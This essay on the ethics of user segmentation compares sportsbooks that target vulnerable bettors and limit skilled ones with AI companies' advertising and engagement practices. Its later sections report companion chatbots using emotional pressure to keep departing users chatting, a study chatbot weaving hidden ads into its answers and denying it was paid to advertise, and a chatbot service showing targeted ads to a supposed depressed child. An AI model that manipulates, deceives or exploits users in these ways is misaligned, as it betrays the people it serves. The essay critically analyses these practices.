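Betfair's algorithm missed someone it should have flagged. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer vulnerable users but also flag many people who are fine. Suppose 2% of a company's 100,000 users are vulnerable, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 vulnerable users and 4,900 of the other 98,000. Only about a quarter of the 6,500 flagged users are vulnerable, even though the detector classifies roughly 95% of all users correctly.

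The result depends heavily on how common vulnerability is:

| Share of users who are vulnerable | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 240 | 4,985 | 4.6% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 24.6% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

In 2021, Entain's chief executive cited the lowest of these rates as the regulator's estimate of problem gambling among British bettors. The Gambling Survey for Great Britain, which uses a newer method, found a rate of about 2.5% among adults in 2023. Neither figure includes people who are vulnerable for only a week.

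A company can improve its flags with a second check, such as a phone call. If the call were as accurate as the detector and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would confirm 1,280 vulnerable users and 245 others, making 84% of confirmed cases correct. It would also wrongly clear 320 vulnerable users, some of whom would hide the problem as Gibson did. At 15 minutes each, 6,500 calls would take 1,625 hours, about a year's work for one person, and PointsBet's responsible gaming department once had only one employee.

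A marketing team could use the same flags without any calls. Suppose a $20 bonus brings in an extra $100 a month from each vulnerable user, as it does from the bettor who is chasing losses, and costs the company $10 for each of the others, as it does for the casual bettor. Sending the bonus to all 6,500 flagged users would gain $160,000 from those correctly flagged and lose $49,000 on the rest, for a profit of $111,000. The campaign would be profitable if more than one flag in 11 was correct.

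Suspending the same 6,500 accounts would cost the company $640,000 a month in revenue from vulnerable users, who bring in $400 each, and $147,000 from the other 4,900, who bring in $30 each. Those 4,900 had done nothing wrong and would be angry, and some would complain to the regulator or move to a competitor, whereas hardly anyone complains about getting a bonus by mistake. This helps explain why a company might demand strong evidence before using a model to protect people, as DraftKings did when it rejected predictive technology for problem gambling, but accept much weaker evidence before using one for a promotion.

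A more accurate detector would not remove the difference. With a perfect one, the bonus campaign would earn $200,000 instead of $111,000, while suspending every vulnerable user would cost $800,000 a month instead of $787,000. Gentler measures, such as FanDuel's prompts, cost less, but any measure that works will reduce the company's revenue. Keith Whyte, then head of the National Council on Problem Gambling, a US organization funded by the gaming industry, told Kahn that this short-term loss discourages companies from adopting such systems. He urged US regulators to consider making them mandatory.

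## When different treatment is exploitation

Companies often treat customers differently, and few people object to most of it. Museums charge students less, language apps explain grammar more simply to beginners, and banks show an extra warning to customers who seem about to send money to a scammer. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) imagine an algorithm that tells people with diabetes or heart disease about health products suited to them. This algorithm would need sensitive data and good predictions, as a targeted betting bonus does, so neither can be what makes the bonus objectionable.

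The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. It adds that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defense. Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) defines exploitation as using a person by taking advantage of a vulnerability. It goes further and argues that exploitation is not wrong by definition, though most people think it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. The dispute is therefore about which advantages are unfair.

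### The argument against targeting vulnerable users

The argument has four premises:

1. The company can tell that a user's choice is impaired or likely to harm them.
2. It uses this information to make the choice more likely.
3. It gains as the user loses.
4. The user would object if they knew.

If all four are true, the company is taking unfair advantage of the user. The bank that warns a customer about a scam can also tell that a choice is likely to do harm, but it uses that information to make the choice less likely.

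A betting company might say that it doesn't know which customers are addicted. A score like the "elasticity" score described by former DraftKings employees can predict losses without recording why a customer responds to an offer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein told Ritholtz (2025), in *At The Money*, that an algorithm "can know" which customers are unrealistically optimistic about a product and exploit their optimism. This is shorthand, because someone who buys after every offer may be optimistic, rich or bored, and the score could be the same in each case.

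On the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exploiters gain unfairly from someone and believe, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs that person. "Ought to have believed" covers a company that has the evidence but doesn't look at it. Suppose 1% of a sportsbook's 100,000 customers bar themselves from betting each year, but 8% of the 10,000 customers with the highest scores do. Those 10,000 would then account for 800 of the 1,000 people who bar themselves. An analyst could find this by combining two tables the company already keeps. A company that sees this pattern, or avoids checking for it, can't plead ignorance. It would have a much better defense if the top scorers barred themselves no more often than other customers.

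Such a pattern is weak evidence about any one person. Lee Gibson, for example, hid his gambling disorder from Betfair. A company can be blameless toward one customer and still have a policy it should know will harm many.

A company can earn money from vulnerable people without using their vulnerability. A casino that stays open until dawn will earn money from people who can't sleep, and a bonus sent to every customer on Friday will reach some who are addicted. That may be careless, but the company hasn't picked those people out. A company that ranks customers by uplift does pick out those who respond most, including people who respond because they are in trouble.

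Sam Antar's lawsuit against BetMGM and other companies makes a more direct allegation, that his VIP hosts recognized his gambling problem and kept sending him bonuses anyway. According to the appeals court opinion in *Antar v. BetMGM, LLC* (Roth, 2025), Antar and his hosts exchanged more than 1,800 text messages between June 2019 and January 2020, including 47 on a day when he said he was going to stop gambling. New Jersey requires such employees to be trained to recognize problem gambling. No court has tested Antar's allegations, but if they are true, the first two premises hold.

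A sportsbook's revenue is its customers' losses, but losing money doesn't by itself make a customer worse off, since people also pay for movies and don't get the money back. Antar argued that his bets were worthless to him because an addicted gambler was bound to lose everything he deposited. The court disagreed, finding that he had received what he paid for, "a gambling experience where winning was not guaranteed." The premise that the company gains as the user loses should therefore be about the user's interests as a whole, and whether they would think the bet worth the money when calmer.

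Price alone doesn't settle whether an exchange is fair. John Locke argued that if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, proposed that a fair price is the one a competitive market would produce if neither side took special unfair advantage of the other's situation or ability to decide. Unlike the captain, an addicted bettor usually gets the same odds as everyone else, but they would be better off not betting. Any unfairness lies in how the company got them to bet. Wertheimer's standard can cover this because it also rules out taking unfair advantage of someone's ability to decide.

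A person can be exploited without being made worse off. A lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is better off than without it, yet most people would say the seller exploited the hiker. Matt Zwolinski and others have challenged this judgment with the non-worseness claim. It holds that if you have a right not to deal with someone at all, dealing with them can't be worse than refusing, provided that you both gain and consent and nobody else is harmed. A sportsbook has no duty to send anyone a bonus, so under those conditions the claim implies that sending one can't be worse than sending nothing.

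The conditions aren't met when a bettor is chasing losses. Someone who ends the month $100 poorer and wishes they hadn't bet has not gained, and their family may suffer too. The claim is stronger for a lonely person who pays twice the usual price for a chatbot that does help. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim, but anyone who objects to the chatbot's price has to explain why a company that overcharges for help is worse than one that doesn't help at all.

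### Would the user object?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. In one of its examples, your friends parade fine martinis in front of you although you shouldn't drink. They are tempting you but not manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing and take it into account. This definition explains why it would matter if a service told a user, "We sent you this bonus because we expect you to lose $100 more after getting it." Few people would welcome that message, but it would show them how the service was trying to influence them.

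A company can show someone an offer while hiding the reason they received it. Susser and colleagues argue that people can decide competently without knowing every influence on them, as long as they can rely on ordinary assumptions about why they are seeing something. A bettor may assume that a bonus rewards loyalty when the company chose them because they were likely to lose more. In the same article, Susser and colleagues judge that Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road are not manipulative, because the messages are neither hidden nor closely targeted, but the researchers would worry if Uber secretly timed them to drivers' bills coming due.

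Antar's case shows that someone can be exploited without being manipulated. The court dismissed his consumer fraud claim partly because he was "fully aware" that the texts were meant to keep him gambling. His awareness is a strong reason to say that nobody deceived him, but it doesn't make the hosts' alleged conduct fair. Some philosophers, including Robert Noggle and Anne Barnhill, think that open temptation or a blatant guilt trip can also be manipulative, so they might call the alleged conduct manipulative even if nobody was deceived.

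Whether a user would object is evidence of whether the treatment is unfair, but it doesn't settle the matter. Kavita Fischer asked her DraftKings host for bonuses and might not have objected to getting them, while skilled bettors object strongly to limits that may be fair. A better test is whether the company relies on the user not knowing. Susser and colleagues' account requires that someone intend the influence to be hidden, so it is hard to apply when a company never thought about what to tell people.

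### Refusing skilled customers

The four premises don't apply when a company limits skilled users. A skilled bettor's judgment is sound, and the company wants them to bet less. They lose an opportunity, but the company isn't using them, so any complaint needs a basis other than exploitation.

Casinos, like other businesses, turn away unprofitable customers. For decades they have excluded card counters, blackjack players who track the cards already dealt and bet more when the odds favor them. Nevada law preserves a casino's right to exclude anyone for any reason, according to Harvard Law School. New Jersey's highest court took the opposite view after Resorts International barred Kenneth Uston, a well-known card counter, in January 1979. *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc.* (Pashman, 1982) held that only the state's casino commission could exclude players for their strategy. The court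 did not decide whether the commission could lawfully ban card counters.

Resorts admitted that different rules could almost eliminate the card counters' advantage, but said they would slow the game and reduce profits. A sportsbook faces a similar choice. It can set its odds more carefully or offer fewer bets, but it is cheaper to let everyone in and then limit those who find errors in its odds. Pashman recognized that casinos need rules that allow a reasonable profit, but warned that excluding people who can play to their advantage "may diminish public confidence" in the games, and that misidentifying card counters could diminish it further.

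A sportsbook could easily make such mistakes. Jack Andrews, a professional bettor, said DraftKings limited him in New Jersey when he was down $600. He said the company's traders later explained that anyone betting on the second inning of a baseball game must know what they are doing (New England Public Media's *'Very disappointing to me'*). They were right about Andrews, but by the same reasoning they would also limit a fan who just likes betting on second innings.

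People have long argued that a license limits a business's right to refuse customers. Gambling and the Law describes an English common law doctrine under which a company with "the monopoly of a public privilege" must serve everyone at a reasonable price. An electric company, for example, can't cut off customers because it dislikes them. The argument is weak against a single sportsbook with several licensed competitors, because it isn't a monopoly. It is stronger if every licensed sportsbook refuses the same people, because they then have nowhere legal to bet.

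The most serious complaint is that sportsbooks could mislead their remaining customers by advertising the wins of bettors they then limit. In Defector's *The Government Is Letting Sports Books Screw You*, a bettor named Wagner says DraftKings promoted his winning ticket and limited him the next morning. A week later, he says, the app would accept no more than $3.63 on a bet. DraftKings declined to comment. This is one bettor's account in the press, but someone who sees such a ticket may think that a person who studies hard enough can win big and keep betting. They may lose for years while they learn, then find that the company won't let them use what they have learned.

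An article from Villanova University argues that bettors are misled into thinking that results depend on skill rather than luck. Skill does matter for a few bettors, which makes the impression more convincing. But a company that removes those bettors makes the impression less true for everyone else.

A court rejected a false-advertising claim by someone a casino had excluded, ruling that such a claim fails if the casino acted lawfully (Gambling and the Law's *Blackjack and the Law Wins Case for Casino*). This reasoning is unconvincing as ethics, because a shop may lawfully run out of a cheap television but shouldn't keep advertising it. A sportsbook could address the complaint by stating its policy on limiting bets in the same advertisements that feature its winners. The complaint is much weaker if the sportsbook markets betting only as entertainment.

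### Are the two practices worse together?

Alec McCarren, a Massachusetts bettor, told the state's regulator that sportsbooks limit smart bettors while offering "predatory VIP programs" to people who consistently lose. He said, "They can't have it both ways." One could reply that the two practices should be judged separately. A betting exchange that welcomed winners could still exploit addicted customers, and limiting winners wouldn't make a sportsbook exploitative if it sent no targeted offers.

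When a sportsbook both limits skilled users and targets vulnerable ones, each practice weakens the excuse for the other. Chess players may exploit each other's weaknesses because both have agreed to a contest and either may win. But the sportsbook is much like someone who plays chess for money in a bar, refuses to play anyone better, and buys drinks for weaker players who are trying to go home. He can't defend the drinks by saying that chess is a fair contest, because he has made it unfair by turning away stronger players. Nor can he say that he refuses strong players only to protect himself from heavy losses, since he uses that protection to take more from weak ones.

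When a sportsbook limits experts' bets but gives bonuses to addicted customers, it is harder for the company to say that it lets adults make their own choices, since it steps in quickly when a customer chooses well. The company still may not be able to identify harm as well as skill, because closing odds give it a clear measure of skill and there is no comparable measure of addiction. Fixing one practice also wouldn't fix the other. If a regulator forced sportsbooks to take larger bets from experts, addicted customers would still get the same bonuses.

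### Defenses and replies

**Consent.** Adults agree to a company's terms and choose to bet. The company can see what they clicked but not what they were thinking, so if consent depended on their state of mind, the company couldn't be sure whether anyone had agreed. The Court of Appeal accepted much of this reasoning in the Sky Betting case. A company must still prove that a user gave a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement. But the court rejected the suggestion, which the company itself supported, that knowing about a user's gambling problem could matter.

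The court ruled on what counts as consent to cookies, data processing and marketing under data protection law, not on whether it is fair to act on that consent. The lost hiker consents to pay $1,000, but the seller still takes unfair advantage. Someone who agrees to receive offers also hasn't clearly agreed to let the company choose those offers by how much more they are likely to lose. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026), a law firm's note on the ruling, says the court's side remarks may have opened the way to a different legal argument.

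Charging people different prices can let some people buy what they otherwise couldn't afford. If a museum charges $20 and a student would pay at most $12, a $10 student ticket benefits both the museum and the student. A ban on personalization would threaten such discounts along with the useful health information. Sunstein and Bar-Gill discuss these drawbacks of a ban in *Algorithmic Harm* (2026), a reply to critics of their book, although they also worry about harm to unsophisticated consumers.

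Whether the access defense works depends on why someone is willing to pay. In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, Bar-Gill distinguishes between what people want and what they mistakenly believe. Suppose two people would each pay $100 for a warranty and the seller charges both $95. The warranty is worth $100 to the first, who gains $5. It is worth only $20 to the second, who greatly overestimates how often the product breaks and so loses $75. A seller that looks only at willingness to pay can't tell them apart. The access defense applies to the student and the first buyer, but not to an offer that someone accepts because they are mistaken.

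Heavy losers subsidize a service that many others enjoy cheaply. In the imaginary company with 1,000 customers, the 50 bettors chasing losses bring in $20,000 of the $47,700 in monthly revenue before bonuses. To replace that money, the company would have to collect about $21 more a month from each of its 940 casual bettors, who now pay $30.

Casual bettors do benefit, but the money comes from people who may be losing their homes. Insurance also moves money between customers, but toward those who have had bad luck. Cross-subsidy is a better defense of limits on skilled bettors. If sportsbooks couldn't limit individuals, they might offer everyone a worse service, and it is reasonable to say casual bettors shouldn't have to pay for experts' profits.

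It is insulting for a company to decide from a score that someone can't be trusted with a bonus, but the decision doesn't take away an adult's right to spend money unwisely. Someone left out of a promotion can still place any bet they could place before. The company already withholds bonuses from customers who wouldn't be profitable, and that isn't usually called paternalism.

If a licensed company stops courting a customer, that customer might move to an illegal site with bigger bonuses and no way to self-exclude. Wood warned of this kind of result, in which a ban on exploitation leaves vulnerable people worse off. The risk is a good reason to measure what happens after a ban. But limits may also drive honest winners to illegal operators, so a company that cites illegal sites to defend its bonuses should explain why it accepts that risk for its skilled customers.

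A licensed company could also stop targeting bonuses and still take bets, so its customers would keep a legal place to gamble. Wood suggested a different response, reducing the vulnerability itself. For gamblers, that could mean treatment or help with debt, which would leave companies with less to exploit.

### A short test

Three questions help separate ordinary personalization from exploitation. Who gains? Would the people affected accept the practice if they knew about it? Is the treatment based on what benefits the user or on their susceptibility?

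| Practice | Who gains | Survives disclosure? | What the treatment follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student discount | Both | Yes | The user's budget |
| Simpler explanations for beginners | Both | Yes | The user's interest |
| Warning about an unusually large deposit | Mainly the user | Yes, though some will find it intrusive | The user's interest |
| Low betting limit for a skilled user | The company, and perhaps casual bettors | Yes, if advertisements are honest about it | The company's costs |
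| Bonus for a bettor who is chasing losses | The company | Probably not | Susceptibility |

An assessment of who gains should compare the result with fair treatment as well as with no deal at all. The hiker's life is saved and the seller gains only $1,000, but the seller has still behaved badly. A company should disclose the purpose of a practice and how it chooses people for it, but need not disclose every detail. A sportsbook has a fair reason to hide exactly how it detects people betting from several accounts, just as a bank does with fraud detection.

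It is hard to tell whether a service is acting on a user's interests or their susceptibility when both lead to the same treatment. A language app that sends more reminders to people who respond to them may be helping them learn. The difference is easier to see when a student answers every reminder but has been awake all night and is no longer learning anything. An app acting in the student's interests would stop sending reminders, so if it sends another because the student always answers, it is acting on susceptibility.

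## How an AI company could sort its users on purpose

In designed segmentation, an AI company chooses to treat some users differently through rules, scores or targeting. A model can also learn to treat users differently during training, without anyone choosing this. Which users a company would want to favor depends on how it makes money, so the same person can be its best customer under one business model and its worst under another.

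### How assistants earn money

Many companies charge a flat monthly fee for their AI assistants. ChatGPT Go, a low-cost plan for OpenAI's assistant, costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose each answer costs the company one cent to produce. A subscriber who asks 100 questions a month earns the company $7, while one who asks 3,000 loses it $22. Heavy users include experts who have learned how much the assistant can do, such as a programmer who gives it work all day. The company earns the most from subscribers who don't use the assistant at all, such as those who have forgotten to cancel. It also loses money on a lonely person who talks to the assistant for hours every night, so a flat fee gives it a reason to want that person to talk less.

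Some companies charge for usage instead, especially when they sell to developers. The programmer, as a heavy user, then becomes a good customer. These companies earn the most from customers who have a lot of work and don't notice waste, and less from careful users. If a coding assistant needs three attempts at a task, the customer pays for all three, while someone who writes a precise request and gets the right result the first time pays for one.

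When an AI company sells advertising, its income depends on what users do when they see an ad. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or bid for a result such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If an advertiser pays $2 a click, a user who clicks on one ad in 50 brings in an average of 4 cents per ad. A user who clicks on one in 1,000 brings in a fifth of a cent, which doesn't cover an answer that costs one cent to produce. The user who rarely clicks may be a skilled one who checks claims, compares prices and ignores recommendations. The user who clicks more often may simply be shopping, or may trust whatever appears near the answer.

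An AI company could also earn a commission on what users buy through its assistant. At 5%, it would get $50 when someone buys a $1,000 laptop, but only $25 if they buy a $500 one that would suit them just as well. It would get nothing from someone who asks the assistant for ten comparisons and then buys from a local shop.

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and ads, all of which bring in more when users stay engaged, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). Long chats still cost the company money, but a user who feels attached may keep an $8 monthly subscription for two years and pay $192, while a casual user who quits after two months pays $16. The lonely person who was a burden to the first company is now among the most valuable customers,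 especially if they also buy extras.

### What a company can change for each user

A sportsbook can vary a customer's betting limit, bonuses and access to a host. An AI company has more to work with.

| What can vary | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ads | In use. OpenAI chooses them by conversation and, if the user's settings allow, by past chats |
| Memory | In use to choose ads as well as to shape answers |
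| Usage limits | In use by plan. Varying them by a user's value within a plan is a possibility |
| Model quality | Companies sell better models on more expensive plans. Varying quality within a plan is a possibility |
| Recommendations | OpenAI's policy is that ads don't influence answers. An experiment shows that they could |
| Tone | Some companion chatbots use emotional appeals by default. Aiming them at susceptible users is a possibility |
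| Notifications | A possibility, though OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT |
| Offers on cancellation | A possibility that OpenAI's advertising principles don't address |

Differences between plans are the least troubling, because users can see what each plan includes and costs. Within a plan, a company could use a cheaper model for users it expects to stay and save its best model for those who might leave. This would be hard for users to notice, because each would see only their own answers.

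Cancellation offers could also favor skilled users. A student who compares three assistants and clicks "cancel" might get half off for three months. Someone who has told the assistant it is the only one they can talk to might get no discount, because the company expects them to stay anyway. The company could learn that a user usually replies to notifications sent at one in the morning, and send more at that hour.

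### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The test began on February 9 with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By August 31, advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and advertisers could buy ads in more than 40 countries. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so that was no more than a dollar per user per year, compared with the $96 a Go subscriber pays. By October, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

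In its January announcement, OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and never let them influence those answers. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalization, and always offer a way to avoid ads. It added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." If the company holds to that, it gives up one of the main reasons to treat a lonely user as valuable.

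OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the ad system uses the current conversation, the text of the ad, and the advertiser's bid and targeting choices to choose an ad. If personalization is on, the system can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads. If it is off, ads are still based on the current chat. OpenAI says that the ad system is separate from the chat model, and that ChatGPT can't see the ads by default.

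Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads. Free users can turn ads off too, but they then get fewer messages a day and lose tools such as image generation. The people who see the most ads will therefore tend to be heavy users who can't or won't pay more. OpenAI tells users about this trade before they choose, so it is more like a museum's student ticket than a bonus sent to someone for secret reasons.

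Advertisers can do some of the sorting themselves. OpenAI lets them use "custom audiences," and the data company LiveRamp was expanding its partnership with OpenAI to let advertisers target their own customers in ChatGPT, according to a report by The Information described in *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026). A shop that had already scored its customers could then try to reach the ones who spend most freely, without OpenAI having to score anyone. When the test began, OpenAI said it would have guardrails against narrow targeting, which could prevent the most precise uses of such lists.

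The company is also exploring experiments that vary ads by region, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These experiments can measure the uplift from ads for whole regions, but not for individuals.

### The promise about sensitive topics

In January, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." It loosened this rule in April. According to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026), medical, legal and financial advice is "no longer categorically blocked," although sensitive conversations still are. OpenAI has revised the policy seven times since March, most recently on November 20.

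OpenAI's current ad rules exclude conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI also bans ads for sports betting and keeps all ads out of discussions about gambling, so the bettor who is chasing losses should get no ads when talking about it.

In other cases, whether users see an ad depends on small differences in what they write. OpenAI may approve American advertisers to promote personal loans and credit cards, but not debt settlement. Someone who asks which personal loan is cheapest might see a loan ad, but they should see no ads if they add that they are about to lose their home. However, people often leave out details that would protect them, and under the policy, a passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out ads.

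*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can recognize sensitive topics among billions of highly personal questions. If 1% of 100 million users had a sensitive conversation in a given week, a filter that caught 95% of those conversations would still leave 50,000 open to ads.

The rules also apply to individual conversations rather than to users. A widow who talks about her husband's death in one chat may see an ad the next morning when she asks about cooking for one. If ad personalization and memory are on, OpenAI can use her past chats to choose that ad. Neither the policy nor the help page makes clear whether OpenAI excludes sensitive chats.

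To keep ads away from vulnerable people, OpenAI has to detect signs of vulnerability. It already estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using clues such as when the account is usually used and what topics the person discusses. It shows no ads to accounts it identifies as minors' accounts. A marketing team could use the same signals, as with sportsbooks' harm-detection models.

Outsiders can count ads, but they can't easily check the filter. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the marketing software company SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on 26% of them, and on 29% of those about healthcare. A user who read only the original announcement would therefore have the wrong idea of where ads appear, and the announcement of the February test still had the old wording after its August update. The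 prompts were shopping questions, so the figures don't show that ads appeared beside personal health conversations.

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. It has kept its promise of independent answers while changing other rules. In September it began testing "Sponsored Agents," which that promise doesn't clearly cover. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as chatbots that businesses pay for and that users can talk to after clicking on an ad. A person who has just received independent advice from ChatGPT can continue the conversation with a seller's chatbot.

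### Google and DeepAI

Companies other than OpenAI also put ads in their AI products. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to personalize ads in 2024. By November 2026, a holiday shopping report was counting ads in ChatGPT and two of Google's AI search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*).

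Google also plans ads for its Gemini chatbot. Its job listing for an engineering director to develop them describes using context from several messages to match people with ads (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). Several messages can reveal much more than a single search, as when someone asks about a rash, then about sleep, then about how to tell an employer about an illness.

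The clearest example of ads reaching people who seem vulnerable comes from DeepAI, a smaller chatbot service. In March 2026, a reporter for The Capitol Forum, a news service that covers regulation, started more than 50 chats there without creating an account. In each chat, the reporter claimed to be 12 and asked about a subject such as health, religion or immigration status. Ads appeared after 45 of 52 prompts, according to *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026).

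In one prompt, a supposed 12-year-old boy with depression asked about antidepressants. The ad below the answer promoted a $39.99 meditation course marketed as helping to end clinical depression. The course page listed one previous student and a teacher who claimed to have been a healer since the time of the lost continent of Lemuria.

DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, said the ads looked so closely targeted because software generated them "in near real time" from the user's prompt and the product. He said the service's terms require anyone under 18 to have a parent's supervision, and that he didn't believe the ads broke privacy law. Amazon said third parties had created the ads for its Audible service without permission. Koah's spokesperson and Baragona said that Koah and Thrad, two advertising companies that work with DeepAI, did not serve the ads.

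The test had no comparison group, so it can't show that DeepAI treats children or depressed people differently. It does show that a user could state an age of 12 and a serious illness in one sentence and still get an ad written around it. The company didn't have to single out depressed children for this to happen, because a system that matches products to whatever people say will also match them to people's troubles unless someone prevents it.

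### Ads inside the answers

ChatGPT's ads appear outside its answers. Tang and colleagues tested a chatbot that works ads into the answers themselves. They told 179 American adults that the study was about a chatbot's personality and randomly assigned them to a version with no ads, unlabeled ads, or ads marked by a "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, or the older GPT-3.5, making six groups of about 30 people. Participants completed three set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, then one of their own, and finally used the chatbot freely for three minutes.

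While users typed, a language model sorted their requests by topic and built a profile of each person's likely age, interests and personality. To imitate an ad auction, the system then randomly picked one of ten products for the topic and prompted the chatbot to mention the product in its answer where relevant.

GPT-4o users who got unlabeled ads rated the answers as more credible and helpful than users who got no ads did. Some mistook the product links for references. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of those with the "Sponsored" link never noticed it, and three or four people clicked on it (the paper gives both numbers). More people than that asked the chatbot about the ads. One reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no.

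The ads sometimes ended up in work that participants would have sent to other people. One cover letter for a teaching job praised "platforms like Canva," a design service whose ad the system had selected. The chatbot's general ability fell so little that no user could notice it from their own conversations. Its score dropped from 64.6% to 62.2% on a broad test of knowledge and from 30.8% to 28.2% on a coding test.

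Participants called the ads manipulative and intrusive once they learned about them, which fits the idea that the practice depends on users not knowing. People may not get used to these ads as they did to ads in search results, because a chatbot may give just one recommendation, while a search engine shows several links next to the ad.

The groups were small, each session lasted about half an hour, and the researchers measured opinions rather than purchases. They also didn't test whether lonely or anxious people were more influenced than others. The experiment shows why OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers matters, since many users wouldn't notice if a company broke such a promise, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT does any of this.

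### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

A company can also earn more from a chatbot by keeping people in the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and classified the ones that used emotional manipulation.

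| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used any of these tactics, which shows that a companion chatbot can work without them.

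The researchers started each conversation fresh, so the apps had no history from which to judge whether a user was lonely. The manipulative replies were therefore the apps' default behavior, not the result of sorting users. The audit can't show where the behavior came from. A company may have instructed its model to reply this way, or the model may have learned this from stories in which lovers beg each other to stay.

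To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell in reply sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 more seconds. Those who were told, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 more seconds. When Jessie pretended to grab the person's arm, people sent 1.6 more messages.

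Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra activity, and enjoyment explained none. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. When Jessie kept pressing one person to stay, they offered to come back after eight that evening.

Staying a minute or two longer does little harm, and the participants were paid and talking to an unfamiliar companion. The effect could be larger or smaller on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In real conversations, people were more likely to say goodbye the longer they had been chatting, so a tactic triggered by farewells will reach the most engaged users most often, even if the company treats everyone alike. A company could go further by testing the replies on a random sample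 of users and then using them only on the kinds of users who stayed.

The company would also have a reason not to do this, because in the last experiment, manipulative replies made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticize it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect. A company that measured only the length of conversations would miss these reactions, while one that tracked them too might keep the subtler tactics and drop the ones that annoy people.

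### How far the comparison with sportsbooks holds

A sportsbook makes money when its customers lose, but an AI company often gains by helping someone. If a user asks an assistant about tents, sees an ad for a good one and buys it for $30 less than they would otherwise have paid, the user, the shop and the AI company all benefit. In that case, the third premise of the exploitation argument, that the company gains as the user loses, is false. It is true of the meditation course sold to a depressed child, so how a company makes money doesn't by itself determine whether the argument applies.

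Skilled users are also much less of a threat to an AI company than skilled bettors are to a sportsbook. A good bettor can expect to win $50 from a sportsbook on a single bet, while someone who ignores an ad costs an assistant's owner perhaps a cent. Heavy users on flat fees cost more, but the company can publish one usage limit for everyone on the plan without identifying the experts. Careful users also help the company because they find its mistakes and other people ask them which assistant to use.

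A person who distrusts one AI assistant can switch to another within a minute, while a skilled bettor may find that every licensed sportsbook limits them. But being able to switch protects some users better than others. Leaving is easy for someone who uses an assistant to fix spreadsheets, but someone who regards an AI companion as their closest friend would lose that friend and everything it has stored about them.

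Trust has commercial value too. Ads bring OpenAI about a dollar a year per user, so it would need the average ad revenue from 96 people to replace one lost Go subscriber. It would be foolish to risk many subscriptions for slightly more clicks. This incentive will weaken if ads bring in more per user, and it discourages only practices that users notice. In the experiment with ads inside answers, people trusted the chatbot with hidden ads at least as much as the one without them.

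An assistant is more worrying than a sportsbook in other respects. Sky Betting and Gaming had about 500 data points on each customer but had to infer distress from deposits and bets. People tell a chatbot that they have lost a job, or that they haven't been able to sleep since their mother died. Tang and colleagues built profiles from no more than half an hour of ordinary tasks, and one participant told the chatbot "you're psychic!" after it correctly guessed their education.

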